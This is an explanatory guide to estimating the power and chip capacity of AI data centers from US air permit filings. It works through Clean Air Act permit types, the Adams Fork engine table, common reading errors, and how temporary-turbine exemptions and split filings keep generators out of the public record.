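# Estimating the size of AI data centers from air permits for onsite turbines and generators

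## Why an AI data center needs an air permit and what the permit can show

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips for training and running AI models. The chips need electricity around the clock. Most sites have diesel generators for power cuts, and a growing number have gas turbines or engines that run all the time. These machines burn fuel and pollute the air, so in the United States their owner usually needs an air permit, which is government permission to build or run them within set emission limits. The permit application normally lists the machines, so an outsider can use it to estimate how much electricity the site could use and, from that, roughly how many chips it could hold.

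### Why power measures size

A chip draws a known amount of electricity at full load, so a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Thomas quotes this remark in *Bypassing the Grid* to explain why Microsoft rents computing capacity from other firms. The industry also prices that capacity by its power. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts (MW) of chips in Vineland, New Jersey, or about $11.6 million per megawatt per year.

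Some companies publish their power figures. The developer Crusoe gave both the power capacity and the number of chips for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, in its 2024 impact report. Many others publish nothing so exact, so outsiders have to estimate the power from other evidence. The research organization Epoch AI relies mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements to build its database of AI data centers, according to its *Methodology*. Owners rarely explain why they don't publish the figure, but one likely reason is that a rival who knows a site's power can estimate its computing capacity and infer something about the owner's plans.

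### Grid supply, backup generators and onsite power plants

Data centers have generally bought their power from the local electric utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). A site that buys all its electricity this way produces no emissions of its own from its main power supply, and an air permit does not directly record that supply.

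Almost every such site also has backup generators, usually diesel, which run only in outages and tests. Regulators call them emergency generators. At AI sites, they also protect computations in progress, which a power cut can wipe out. The main units are 2 to 3 MW each, with smaller ones for lighting and security, according to *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a permitting consultant's presentation to Pennsylvania's regulator. Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) reports 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts (GW). The average is about 2.6 MW per generator, which is within the consultant's range.

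An onsite power plant is a set of turbines, engines or fuel cells that directly supplies a data center as a main source of power. The industry also calls this behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Such plants were rare until 2025. By mid-2026 Thomas, who runs the market tracker Cleanview, had found 59 US data centers planning about 90 GW of onsite generation, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity.

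Developers generate power onsite mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. In the part of Virginia with the most data centers, the wait can last seven years. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data center agreements between March 2023 and July 2025. In Texas, large customers waiting to connect had asked for about 226 GW by November 2025, nearly four times the total at the end of 2024. Thomas estimates that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year, so a 100 MW site that opens a year late forgoes more than $1 billion. Losses that large make a costly or inefficient generator easy to justify. The big, efficient turbines that utilities buy have long lead times, so developers have turned to trailer-mounted gas generators, turbines derived from jet engines, and large piston engines.

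One site can use all three kinds of supply, either at the same time or one after another. Epoch AI expects nearly every data center with its own power plant to connect to the grid at some point. The first step in reading a permit is to establish which kind of machine it covers, because a backup fleet is a clue to the load that the owner wants to protect in an outage, whereas an onsite plant provides some or all of the site's supply.

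### What the Clean Air Act requires

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, regulates "stationary sources". The eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the online text of the federal rule, defines a stationary source as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits or may emit a regulated pollutant. A row of forty generators normally counts as one source, because the rule combines all polluting activities that belong to the same industrial grouping, are on contiguous or adjacent land, and are controlled by the same owner or operator. If a power company owns and runs the turbines next door, it may file separately. The data center's permit will then cover only the diesel generators, and someone using it to count megawatts could miss the turbines.

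Owners must get an air permit before construction, through a program called New Source Review. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About New Source Review* lists three types of permit: one for new major sources where the air meets national standards, one for new major sources where it does not, and one for minor sources. State and local agencies issue most of them. A permit specifies what the owner may build, how much the equipment may emit and often how the owner must run it, so the file contains a lot of engineering detail.

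For major sources, the federal rule forbids the owner to "begin actual construction" without a permit, and this includes laying foundations and underground pipework for the polluting equipment. Permit documents should therefore let an analyst learn of a power plant before its construction begins. That lead time may shrink, because in May 2026 EPA proposed to let developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing before they receive the permit. Truthout reported that Virginia issued similar guidance for minor sources in January 2026, though developers there must still wait for the permit before installing the generators.

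How strict a review the owner faces depends on the site's potential to emit, which is the most pollution the site could release in a year, given its equipment and any enforceable limits on how the owner uses it. The tonnage in a permit is therefore a poor guide to how much the machines actually run. For a turbine without a limit on its hours, the calculation uses all 8,760 hours of the year. For a backup generator, EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* repeats guidance from 1995 that 500 hours is a reasonable default. Barnes puts routine testing at about 10 hours a year per generator, so the default can be fifty times the hours a generator runs in a year without outages.

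A source is major if its potential to emit reaches the threshold that applies to it, and otherwise it is minor. The Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, sets the threshold at 100 tons a year of any one pollutant for a list of industries that includes large steam-electric plants, and at 250 tons for all other sources. The 250-ton threshold normally applies to diesel generators and simple gas turbines, which have no steam stage. Other parts of the Act set separate thresholds for areas where the air already fails a national standard.

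Many sites would be major sources if their machines could run without restriction, but are minor because the owner accepts an enforceable limit. EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, calls these "synthetic minor" sources, as opposed to "true minor" sources, which stay under the threshold without a limit. Barnes describes synthetic minor status as the general practice for data centers. The most important pollutant is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), and the limit may cap the tons emitted, hours run or gallons of fuel burned per year.

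A limit on operating hours can let a site install many more generators without becoming a major source. Suppose a diesel generator emits 40 pounds of NOx an hour. At 500 hours a year, that makes 10 tons, so the twenty-fifth generator would bring the site to 250 tons and make it a major source. If the owner accepts a cap of 100 hours per generator, each one counts for only 2 tons, and the site can have 124 and remain a minor source. The cap barely restricts the owner, because the generators were unlikely to run longer than that anyway.

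A minor permit mainly saves the owner time. S&P Global reports that minor permits come faster and spare the applicant the extensive and sometimes expensive environmental review required of a major source. A major source must also meet an emissions limit that the agency sets case by case, based on the best available control technology. The law firm Gibson Dunn confirms in *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* that a federally enforceable limit is enough to keep a site out of major-source review, even if its unrestricted emissions would exceed the threshold.

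So a data center with only minor permits can still be allowed to emit a lot. According to The Texas Tribune, the developers of Stargate Abilene got permission in 2024 for 10 gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators using only minor permits, of the standardized kinds that Texas calls "permits by rule" and "standard permits". These allow the site to emit about 1,000 tons of harmful pollutants a year in total. The total can be well above 250 tons because the thresholds apply to each pollutant separately. Amazon's minor permits in Northern Virginia together allow 4,200 tons of NOx a year, by the Sierra Club's count. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a data center has low emissions because it is classed as a minor source. EPA (2026), in a press release, describes minor sources as having relatively low emissions in general, which may be true of the laundromats and repair shops that are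 also in the category.

The current federal rule requires states to make the applicant's information available for public inspection and allow 30 days for comment, for both minor and major sources. In July 2026, EPA proposed letting each state decide whether to do this for minor sources. Daly (2026) reports in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center plans* that the agency expects to finalize the rule in 2027. Since most data centers hold minor permits, the change would affect the files that an analyst needs.

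### From a list of machines to a number of chips

An estimate of cluster size from an air permit goes through six steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. Count the machines in the filing. The main risk is that the list does not match the site, because the owner has changed its plans or has brought in temporary turbines under a claimed exemption.
2. Add up their nameplate capacity, the maximum electrical output of each machine as rated by its maker, in megawatts. Errors come mostly from filings that give an engine's mechanical power or its fuel intake instead of its electrical output.
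3. Reduce that to usable power, meaning what the machines can dependably deliver together. The unknown here is how many of them are spares.
4. Relate usable power to facility power, the peak power of the whole data center, including cooling and electrical losses. The two can differ widely, because the machines may supply only part of the site.
5. Divide by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) to get IT power, the peak power of the servers, storage and network equipment alone. Outsiders usually have to assume this ratio.
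6. Divide IT power by the power that each chip needs, with its share of the server and network. The biggest uncertainty is which chip the owner has installed.

The second step is often simple multiplication. Meta's planned gas plant in El Paso, Texas, has 813 small generators, which Thomas identifies as a 450-kilowatt model, for a total of 366 MW.

Estimating usable power takes more judgment because owners buy more generators than they need, so that the servers keep running when one fails or is down for repairs. Engineers write this redundancy as N+1 or N+2, where N is the number of machines needed to carry the load. Onsite plants need a larger margin than backup fleets because they run all the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that gas plants are typically down for maintenance a third or more of the year, and quotes the energy entrepreneur Jigar Shah, who doubts that developers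 have worked out how to run such plants around the clock. Developers respond that they can use backup generators. Some of the nameplate capacity is therefore spare, and an analyst who counts all of it as load will overestimate the site's size.

The fourth step can instead make the estimate too low. According to Epoch AI, owners often install enough backup generators to carry the site's full peak load, but sometimes install far less, a practice that is becoming more common at the largest AI data centers. Onsite turbines may cover only the first buildings of a campus. At Abilene, for example, the 10 turbines have a capacity of 360 MW. Epoch AI puts facility power at about 147 MW per building, so the turbines could carry two buildings and part of a third. Crusoe installed them so that computing could start before the full grid connection was ready, and an estimate based on their capacity alone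 would miss most of the campus.

Peak PUE is less of a problem. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better evidence. For a site with 100 MW of facility power, that leaves 83 MW or 71 MW for the IT equipment. Companies usually publish an annual average instead, which tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Using an annual average in the fifth step will overstate the IT power.

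For the last step, an analyst who does not know the chip model has to guess it from the owner and the date. To compare sites that use different chips, analysts convert the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing capacity.

### What a permit cannot show

Besides details of the turbines and generators, permit files can contain site blueprints, addresses, the number of planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner, according to Epoch AI. The owner is often not the company that uses the chips. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from firms like Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. A permit in the name of a property developer or landlord may leave the tenant unknown. If a site has several tenants, each one's share can remain unknown even after their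 names come out.

The permit also does not show what the chips compute. A gas turbine burns the same fuel whether the servers it powers are training a new model, answering questions from the public or doing ordinary cloud work. The permit gives at most an upper bound on the power available for any of these.

A permit also doesn't show that the machines exist. Of the roughly 90 GW of onsite generation in Thomas's survey, 36% had a permit but no construction under way, 1.2% was under construction, and only about 2 GW was operating. The permitted capacity with no construction under way was therefore about sixteen times the operating capacity, most of which was at the two Colossus sites of Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. Some of the unbuilt projects will shrink, stall or change equipment before they start. Others will go ahead on schedule, and satellite photographs of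 turbines on concrete pads are likely to be the first sign.

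## Finding the permit filings and reading them

State and local agencies each keep their own permit files, so a search begins with the site's location. News reports often name only a county. When Epoch AI learned that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for recently cleared land in satellite images and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site the researchers had already identified in Indiana.

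### Searching for a filing

The search starts with identifying which agency issues air permits at the site. This is usually the state's environmental department, but some counties and cities run their own programs. The Shelby County Health Department issues them in Memphis, so a search of Tennessee's state files could miss the permit. California has regional air districts, and UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, the source list of a public data center tracker, also lists the state energy commission's dockets. A site near a state border may need searches in both states. For example, Colossus 2 is in Memphis, but its power plant is in Mississippi.

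The next step is to search the agency's database by address as well as by company name, because the address stays the same when a project changes hands. Once a document turns up, its facility number is the best search term. In West Virginia, that number brings up everything on file, while a permit number brings up only that permit's documents, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *NSR Permit Applications* page. The page also includes the public username and password and a note that most permit numbers work only without the leading "R". A search for "R13-3715", copied from a public notice, will therefore find nothing.

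If the company's name produces no results, the applicant may be a subsidiary or a power contractor. The cloud company Nscale is behind a project in Mason County, West Virginia, whose first phase is a 2.16 GW off-grid data center, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). The state lists the project under Monarch Cloud Campus, LLC. xAI's turbines in Southaven are in the name of a subsidiary, MZX Tech. A search limited to data centers will also miss a power contractor's application if it carries the industry code for electricity generation.

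To find the right name, a researcher can check county parcel records, which give the owner of the land, and tax agreements, which often name both a developer and its local subsidiary. Many applicants must also publish a legal notice in a newspaper. TransGas Development Systems, a power developer, published a notice for one of its West Virginia plants in the *Williamson Daily News* two weeks after applying for the permit. EPA's compliance and enforcement database, ECHO, can supply a facility number if the site already has one.

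If nothing appears, the last step is a public records request. Epoch AI notes that some local governments put no permit documents online, so an empty search doesn't prove that no filing exists. The request should include the address and every company name found so far, and cover the application, the emission calculations, all letters with the applicant, and any inquiry to the agency about whether the site needs a permit. These inquiries can describe machines that never appear in a permit, and West Virginia lists them separately as "permit determinations".

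### Virginia's public list

The search is much easier in Virginia, where the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) lists data center permits on a web page, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026). The page had nearly 200 entries as of September 8, 2026. Each entry gives the site's name, registration number, permit date, permit type, county and regional office. The page also gives a contact for questions and instructions for requesting records.

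The list still takes some interpretation. "SI NVA01 ABS, LLC" means little on its own, but another entry, "STACK Infrastructure Data Center - SI NVA06A LLC", shows that "SI" stands for the developer STACK Infrastructure. Many of the sites have little to do with AI, including those of banks, a hospital group and the mortgage company Freddie Mac. One entry may also cover several buildings. For example, one Amazon permit in Loudoun County covers seven.

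A single site can also have several entries. Visa's data center in Loudoun County has four, numbered 73643-1, 73643-3, 73643-4 and 73643-5. The part before the hyphen identifies the site and the part after it identifies the permit, so an analyst should group the entries by the first part before counting anything. Microsoft's East Coast Data Center appears twice because it has a construction permit and an operating permit, which can cover the same generators.

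The list doesn't give the number of generators or their capacity, so an analyst has to open each permit to find them. Virginia plans a public generator database, due in January 2027, which should fill this gap if it gives each machine's rating. Analysts could then total the generators at a site or across a county without reading hundreds of pages. The list also omits pending applications, which are the earliest evidence of a new project. West Virginia's list shows open applications but drops them once the state issues the permit.

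### What is in a permit file

A complete file contains most of the following documents, though the names vary by state.

| Document | What it contains | Use in estimating size |
|---|---|---|
| Application forms | Applicant, address, industry code, planned start date | Connects the site to a company |
| Equipment table | Engines, turbines and tanks, with their ratings | Gives the number of machines and their capacity |
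| Emission calculations | Assumed hours, load and fuel for each machine | Separates main supply from backup, and can reveal spares |
| Air-quality modeling | Location, height and exhaust flow of each stack | Allows a comparison with satellite images |
| Site plan | Layout of buildings and equipment | Shows how many buildings the owner plans |
| Letters with the regulator | Questions, corrections and changes of plan | Shows which equipment list is current |
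| Regulator's evaluation | An engineer's account of the project and the rules that apply | Often states the power in megawatts |
| Draft permit | Proposed limits, open to public comment | Shows what the regulator is ready to approve |
| Final permit | Binding limits | Shows what the owner may install and run |

Smaller files may lack some of these. Modeling is the most likely to be missing, because states often require it only of major sources. Colossus 2's site on Tulane Road in Memphis has a modeling document, but West Virginia required none for the Adams Fork Data Center Energy Campus, a proposed plant that could power a data center more than ten times the size of a typical one.

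The regulator's evaluation is usually the best place to start. *Public Meeting concerning TransGas Development Systems, LLC* (2025), the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's slides on Adams Fork, describes the evaluation as the reasoning behind the department's preliminary decision. The draft permit then turns the assumptions in that reasoning into enforceable limits. The two are best read together, since a number in the evaluation may explain a permit limit that otherwise looks arbitrary.

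### Reading the Adams Fork equipment table

TransGas wants to build Adams Fork on a golf course in Mingo County, West Virginia. The plant would have no grid connection and would supply data centers next door. The draft of the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Construction Permit R13-3715* has this equipment table, shown here with the five kinds of chemical tank combined in one row:

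| Unit | Description | Year installed | Design capacity | Control device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1S–117S | Engines 1–117 | 2026 | 28,194 hp each | 1C–117C |
| 118S–157S | 40 diesel tanks | 2026 | 170,000 gallons each | None |
| DM | Five sets of 39 chemical tanks | 2026 | 4,600 gallons each | None |
| UNLOAD | Diesel truck unloading | 2026 | 3,907,000 gallons | None |

**Unit.** The first row covers 117 engines, so counting rows would give the wrong number. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* lists 39 powerhouses with three engines each, which makes 117. Each powerhouse has one tank of each chemical, so the engine count can be checked by multiplying the number of tanks of any one chemical by three.

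The table has no model column, and TransGas withheld the model number as confidential. An analyst could have used it to look up the manufacturer's electrical rating. The evaluation does give the engines' speed, 89 revolutions per minute, which is typical of the very large engines that drive cargo ships.

**Rating.** The table gives each engine's mechanical power in horsepower. One horsepower is 0.7457 kilowatts, so 28,194 hp is about 21 MW. The evaluation also uses 21 MW as each engine's maximum output, for a total of 2,457 MW of installed power across the 117 engines. It rates each generator at 25 MW, for a total nameplate capacity of 2,925 MW, but the engines aren't powerful enough to drive the generators at that level.

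The most useful figure for estimating the size of the data centers is the continuously delivered power, which is lower than either total. The evaluation gives this as 1,796 MW, from 114 engines running at 75% of 21 MW each, with three more in reserve. This appears to leave out generator losses. If the generators convert 97% of the mechanical power into electricity, the plant would deliver about 1,740 MW. The plant has a large margin for breakdowns. The evaluation describes a case in which 31 engines are down and the other 86 still deliver full power by running at 99.4% load.

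The permit's operating conditions describe the plant's fuel use. The engines normally burn natural gas, with a little diesel to ignite it, and can switch entirely to diesel if the gas supply fails. The tanks hold 6.8 million gallons of diesel, enough to run 114 engines for about 75 hours at the permit's maximum rate for diesel operation. The table lists no separate backup generators, but the data centers could still apply for their own.

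**Hours limit.** The draft's "Annual Operational Limitation" condition only requires the owner to record hours and fuel. The binding limit is on annual emissions, including 194.3 tons of NOx. The evaluation derives that limit from a bad year in which each engine runs for all 8,760 hours, including 567 at high load and 192 on diesel. These are the hours of a main power supply, far above the 500-hour default for a backup generator.

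The emission calculations also show how many engines the applicant expects to run. Multiplying the hourly NOx limits by the hours in each operating mode gives about 3,417 pounds per engine per year, or 195 tons for 114 engines and 200 tons for 117. The permit's limit is very close to 195 tons, so the calculation evidently leaves out the three reserve engines. The same check can work at other sites whose files don't say which machines are spares.

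**Controls.** The codes 1C to 117C refer to a separate condition that describes an oxidation catalyst, selective catalytic reduction (SCR, an exhaust treatment that removes most nitrogen oxides) and a four-stage wet system. SCR used to be a fairly good sign that a diesel engine was meant to run for long periods. It is becoming a weaker sign because, for applications received since July 1, 2026, Virginia presumes that data centers will fit SCR or an equivalent even to emergency generators.

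The 2026 installation date was a plan. State engineers saw no construction or equipment when they visited in May 2025, and the state published the draft that July. Legal Newsline reports that residents have since sued TransGas and three federal agencies over the project. An analyst should record these engines as proposed until there is evidence that they have arrived.

The final permit, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Construction Permit R13-3715* (2025), keeps the 117 engines but allows only 114 to operate at once, which makes the assumption in the emission calculations enforceable. It also caps natural gas at about 107.7 billion cubic feet a year. At the permit's hourly fuel rates, this cap is 9% more than 114 engines would need to run at normal load all year, but only 78% of what they would need at full power. The plant can therefore sustain its 1,796 MW, but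 not its full installed power.

The diesel figure changed too. The draft's 3.9 million gallons a year covered only normal operation, in which diesel ignites the gas. The final permit allows 21.3 million gallons across all operating modes, enough to cover the 192 hours on diesel alone. Someone who read only the draft might have concluded that the plant could barely run on diesel.

### Common reading errors

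The most common error is to mistake an engine's power for the generator's electrical output. Treating horsepower as kilowatts gives Adams Fork a capacity of 3,299 MW, 34% above the correct conversion. Even the correct conversion gives only mechanical power. A backup generator with a 4,000 hp engine has about 2,980 kW at the shaft and perhaps 2,800 kW of electrical output after losses. If the file gives both ratings, the generator's is normally the better one to use, but Adams Fork shows why it is worth checking that the engine can supply that much power.

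Counting fire pumps as generators causes a smaller error. Many data centers have diesel engines that pump water to the sprinklers, and a permit may list them with the generators as emergency engines, though they produce no electricity. If a site has 40 generators of 2.5 MW and two fire pumps, multiplying all 42 engines by 2.5 MW overstates the generator capacity by 5 MW. Fire pumps are usually much smaller than the main generators, so an unusually low horsepower rating is a reason to read the engine's description.

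Amendments can cause much larger errors. Suppose a data center has a permit for 8 generators and applies for 7 more. The new permit may list all 15, and adding the two permits' counts would give 23. The safest method is to start from the latest permit and look for a statement that it replaces an earlier one. If there is none, comparing the unit numbers and serial numbers will usually show whether the machines are the same. Adding the counts is correct when the later permit lists only the new machines.

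Readers can also mistake two projects for one. TransGas applied on the same day for a second plant, Adams Fork Harless, with the same 117 engines and 2,457 MW of installed power. The plants are at different locations and the state treats them as two facilities, but the second application looks like a duplicate because the permit numbers are consecutive and both plants are in Mingo County. Dropping one would halve the proposed capacity counted.

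Finally, some applications list alternatives because the owner has not yet chosen a supplier. For example, a table might list 30 turbines of 16 MW and 12 turbines of 40 MW as two options. Each option provides 480 MW, but adding every row gives 960 MW. Words such as "or", "option" and "scenario" are obvious signs of alternatives, and the emission calculations often confirm this by including only the more polluting option. If the options differ in capacity, an analyst should keep both totals as a range until a revised application, a final permit or a photograph shows which machines the owner chose.

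## Permit rules that keep generators out of the public record

An air permit lists only the machines the rules require, so a data center with a small permit, or no permit, can still be very large. At the two Colossus sites near Memphis, regulators let xAI run dozens of gas turbines without permits because they considered the turbines temporary. Other developers have obtained permits before neighbors could learn of them, split one campus's power supply between two applications, or kept equipment details confidential. The missing information differs in each case, and so do the places where an observer has to look for it.

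### Temporary turbines

Whether a trailer-mounted turbine needs an air permit depends on whether it is a stationary source or a "nonroad engine", a category that includes the engines in bulldozers and portable generators. The Clean Air Act controls pollution from nonroad engines mainly through standards for manufacturers, and it excludes these engines from its definition of a stationary source. Their owner therefore needs no New Source Review permit for them, however many are on one site.

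Under EPA's engine regulations, an engine can qualify as nonroad if it is portable, for example because it is on wheels, skids or a trailer. It stops qualifying if it stays at one location for more than 12 consecutive months. If another engine replaces it and does the same job, the time both engines spend there counts toward the same 12 months.

The argument for exempting xAI's turbines is that they sit on trailers and will leave within a year. For Colossus 1, the Shelby County Health Department said it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in place for more than 364 days. Mississippi's environmental department classifies the Southaven turbines as portable units under state law and temporarily exempts them, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. xAI did not answer Floodlight's questions, but said in 2025 that its temporary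 units in Memphis complied with all applicable laws.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that opposes the turbines, argues that xAI violated the Clean Air Act at both sites. The main obstacle to the exemption is another part of the nonroad definition, which excludes any engine subject to a federal performance standard for stationary sources. EPA has had such a standard for gas turbines since the 1970s. On this reading, a turbine needs a permit from its first day, even if it has wheels or will leave soon.

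This second reading looks stronger under federal law, and EPA has sided with it. When the agency issued new turbine standards in January 2026, it warned that exempting these machines could leave them with no emission standards, Floodlight reports. Mississippi responded that the rule left permitting decisions to the states and changed nothing at Southaven. EPA declined to answer Floodlight's questions about the Southaven turbines and referred it to the local authorities. A machine may therefore need a permit under federal law and never get one, because the agency that would issue the permit disagrees that one is required.

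An analyst who relies on the permit file then has no record of how many machines there are, or of their models and ratings. A permit for the site's permanent turbines can make this worse because it looks complete. Some of the missing information may be elsewhere in the agency's files. For example, Floodlight obtained public records showing how many of the unpermitted Southaven turbines had run. A records request for such a site should therefore ask about "temporary", "portable" and "mobile" units by name.

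### EPA's January 2026 turbine rule

EPA's January rule, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), sets performance standards, which are national emission limits, for turbines whose construction began after December 13, 2024. These standards are separate from the permit that allows an owner to install a turbine. The rule also adds a category for turbines in temporary use, which readers can easily mistake for a two-year exemption from permits.

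The temporary category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of fuel an hour. At 35% efficiency, that is about 87 MW of electricity, well above the 36 MW of each turbine at Abilene. A turbine can stay in the category for up to 24 months at one location, according to EPA's fact sheet on the rule, *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). If it stays longer, it loses its temporary status retroactively, and the owner may have been in violation from the start. The owner can't extend the period by replacing one temporary turbine with another, but can use temporary turbines in place of permanent ones that are down for maintenance.

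The owner of a temporary turbine gets a looser emission limit and less paperwork. A temporary turbine burning natural gas may emit 25 parts per million (ppm) of NOx, while a new medium-sized turbine that runs most of the year must meet 15 ppm. The owner doesn't have to test the turbine every year and keeps the manufacturer's certificate on site, where it is little help to an outsider.

The category's full name is "stationary temporary combustion turbines", and stationary turbines remain subject to the ordinary permit rules. In *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), the law firm Clark Hill describes the rule as a significant reduction in permit obligations. The rule does significantly reduce what a permit requires, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

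The word "temporary" in a filing is also weak evidence of what the equipment is like. The consultancy Trinity Consultants notes in *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026) that these turbines do not have to be portable, so a developer could bolt them to concrete and still use the category. An analyst who finds them should note the installation date and check the site again after 24 months, when the owner must have removed them or brought them under the ordinary standards.

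The rule also contains a true exemption for portable turbines that meet the definition of a nonroad engine, but nobody can use it yet. According to Trinity Consultants, it will become available only when EPA adopts nonroad emission standards and a certification process for portable turbines. In May 2026 the law firm Frantz Ward wrote in *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* that the agency was exploring this route, which could let developers bypass New Source Review. Observers would lose more information under this exemption than under the temporary category. EPA certifies nonroad engines by model, so the public record would show that a type of turbine met the standard but not where anyone had installed one.

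### Missing operating records

The January rule also affects the records that show how much a plant runs, because it exempts many turbines at smaller sources from Title V operating permits. These permits collect all of a site's air pollution requirements in one document. States can still require them, but where they don't, an analyst has to assemble the equipment list from separate construction permits.

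The other change may matter more for large plants. In July 2026, EPA announced guidance that the Acid Rain Program does not apply to power plants with no connection to a public grid (EPA, 2026). Generating units in the program report their hourly emissions and electrical output to EPA, which publishes the data. An analyst could use the data to see a plant's load rise as the servers start up, but an off-grid plant will not appear in them unless another program requires it to report.

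The January rule now requires owners to submit their turbine performance tests to EPA electronically, including tests of turbines under the older standards. These reports are useful because they can confirm that a particular machine exists and has run. There will be fewer reports for temporary turbines than for permanent ones, because temporary turbines are exempt from annual testing.

### Fast approvals in Texas and Ohio

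Texas regulators can approve hundreds of generators before most people know about the application. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025 to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. The state approved them 22 days later, on January 14, according to The Texas Tribune's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants*. A research analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, told the newspaper that many gas projects of up to 500 MW had received permits within a month.

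The speed deprives observers of advance warning, but not necessarily of the equipment list. The Misae filing gives both the number of generators and their total capacity, which works out to about 2.5 MW per generator. Someone who checks the Texas database every quarter could miss the entire application period and still find the permit, but someone who relies on newspaper notices might miss both.

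Texas issues permits by rule and standard permits without public notice or a comment period. At least 38 Texas data centers have received minor permits for onsite power sources since 2024, covering more than 2,100 backup diesel generators, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. More than half of the data centers gave the state NOx estimates just below the level that would have required a fuller review. A Vantage data center near San Antonio may emit 99.8 tons a year, where the threshold is 100. In Whitney, CyrusOne estimated 249.1 tons against a threshold of 250, according to a longer version of the Floodlight story.

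A figure so close to the limit does little to show how many generators there are, because an owner can fit more of them under the same total by accepting a lower limit on each one's operating hours. CyrusOne's permit covers hundreds of generators, so an analyst needs the equipment table and the hours limit as well as the tonnage.

A first permit may also cover only a small part of the final site. The year after Stargate Abilene received minor permits for 10 turbines and 62 diesel generators, its developers applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. Vantage began with minor permits for 22 diesel generators in San Antonio and now wants more than 80. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that the staged filings at Abilene could violate the agency's policy of reviewing a project as a whole. James Doty, who worked for the Texas regulator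 for nearly 30 years, doubted that the expansion was a late decision.

A campus can grow for ordinary reasons, such as a new tenant or a delayed grid connection, and the filings alone cannot show what the developer intended. Whatever the intent, the first permit is a poor guide to the final size. In May 2025, Abilene's developers were already advertising contracts for 1.2 GW, more than three times the capacity of the 10 turbines. Land purchases, power contracts and marketing material can reveal a larger plan long before the second application does.

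Ohio's fast route is different because it covers siting approval for the power plant, which is separate from the air permit. House Bill 15, signed in 2025, created a 45-day process for onsite generation with no public notice, no hearing and no required consultation with local officials, according to Thomas. The siting case is therefore no longer an early source of information. Rives (2026) reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that Ohio's environmental agency still holds a 30-day comment period on all its New Source Review permits, including minor ones. The air permit may therefore be the first public document to describe the machines.

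The Ohio agency supports EPA's proposal to make public participation optional for minor permits because it wants the freedom to tailor the process. If Ohio used that freedom to drop the comment period, both routes could end before an outsider knew where to look.

### Split filings

Project Jupiter is a planned data center campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, that will supply computing capacity to OpenAI. In late 2025 Acoma LLC, a company affiliated with the developer BorderPlex Digital Assets, applied for air permits for two microgrids on the campus, an "east" and a "west" one. A microgrid is a power plant that can run independently of the public grid. The Albuquerque Journal's *Project Jupiter permit applications forecast massive carbon fuel use* reports that the applications together covered 41 gas turbines and more than 2.8 GW. Developers had earlier told the county to expect 700 to 900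 MW in the first phase and up to 1 GW in total.

The east microgrid would emit 248.9 tons of NOx a year and the west one 249.97, both just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. As a single source, they would emit about 499 tons and need a major permit. The state applied the federal test of contiguous or adjacent land and treated them as separate because their parcels do not touch, though it acknowledged that both would power the same campus.

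An attorney at the Center for Biological Diversity told the Journal that the split was a way around regulation. BorderPlex said that the data center buildings had to be close together, which left room for the power plants only at two locations about 1.25 miles apart. Both accounts are compatible with the figures, though two independent designs would be unlikely to land within about a ton of the same threshold by chance. The motive doesn't matter for estimating cluster size, which depends on whether the plants supply the same computers, regardless of whether they legally count as one source of pollution.

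To add up split filings, an analyst should first search for other applications with the same applicant, parent company, consultant or customer, particularly those filed within a few weeks of each other. Comparing the equipment tables and stack coordinates then ensures that a machine listed in both files is counted only once. The analyst can then add the capacities and compare the total with the planned load of the campus. Two plants linked by cables may share one set of spare machines, but plants that serve separate buildings will each need their own.

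Project Jupiter's estimated greenhouse gas emissions provide an independent check on the capacity listed in its two applications. An environmental attorney quoted in the Journal put the plant's emissions at 12.7 million metric tons a year. Burning 1 MMBtu of natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, so the plant would burn about 239 million MMBtu a year. At 9.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, that fuel would generate roughly 25 million megawatt-hours, equivalent to about 2.9 GW running all year, which is close to the listed capacity.

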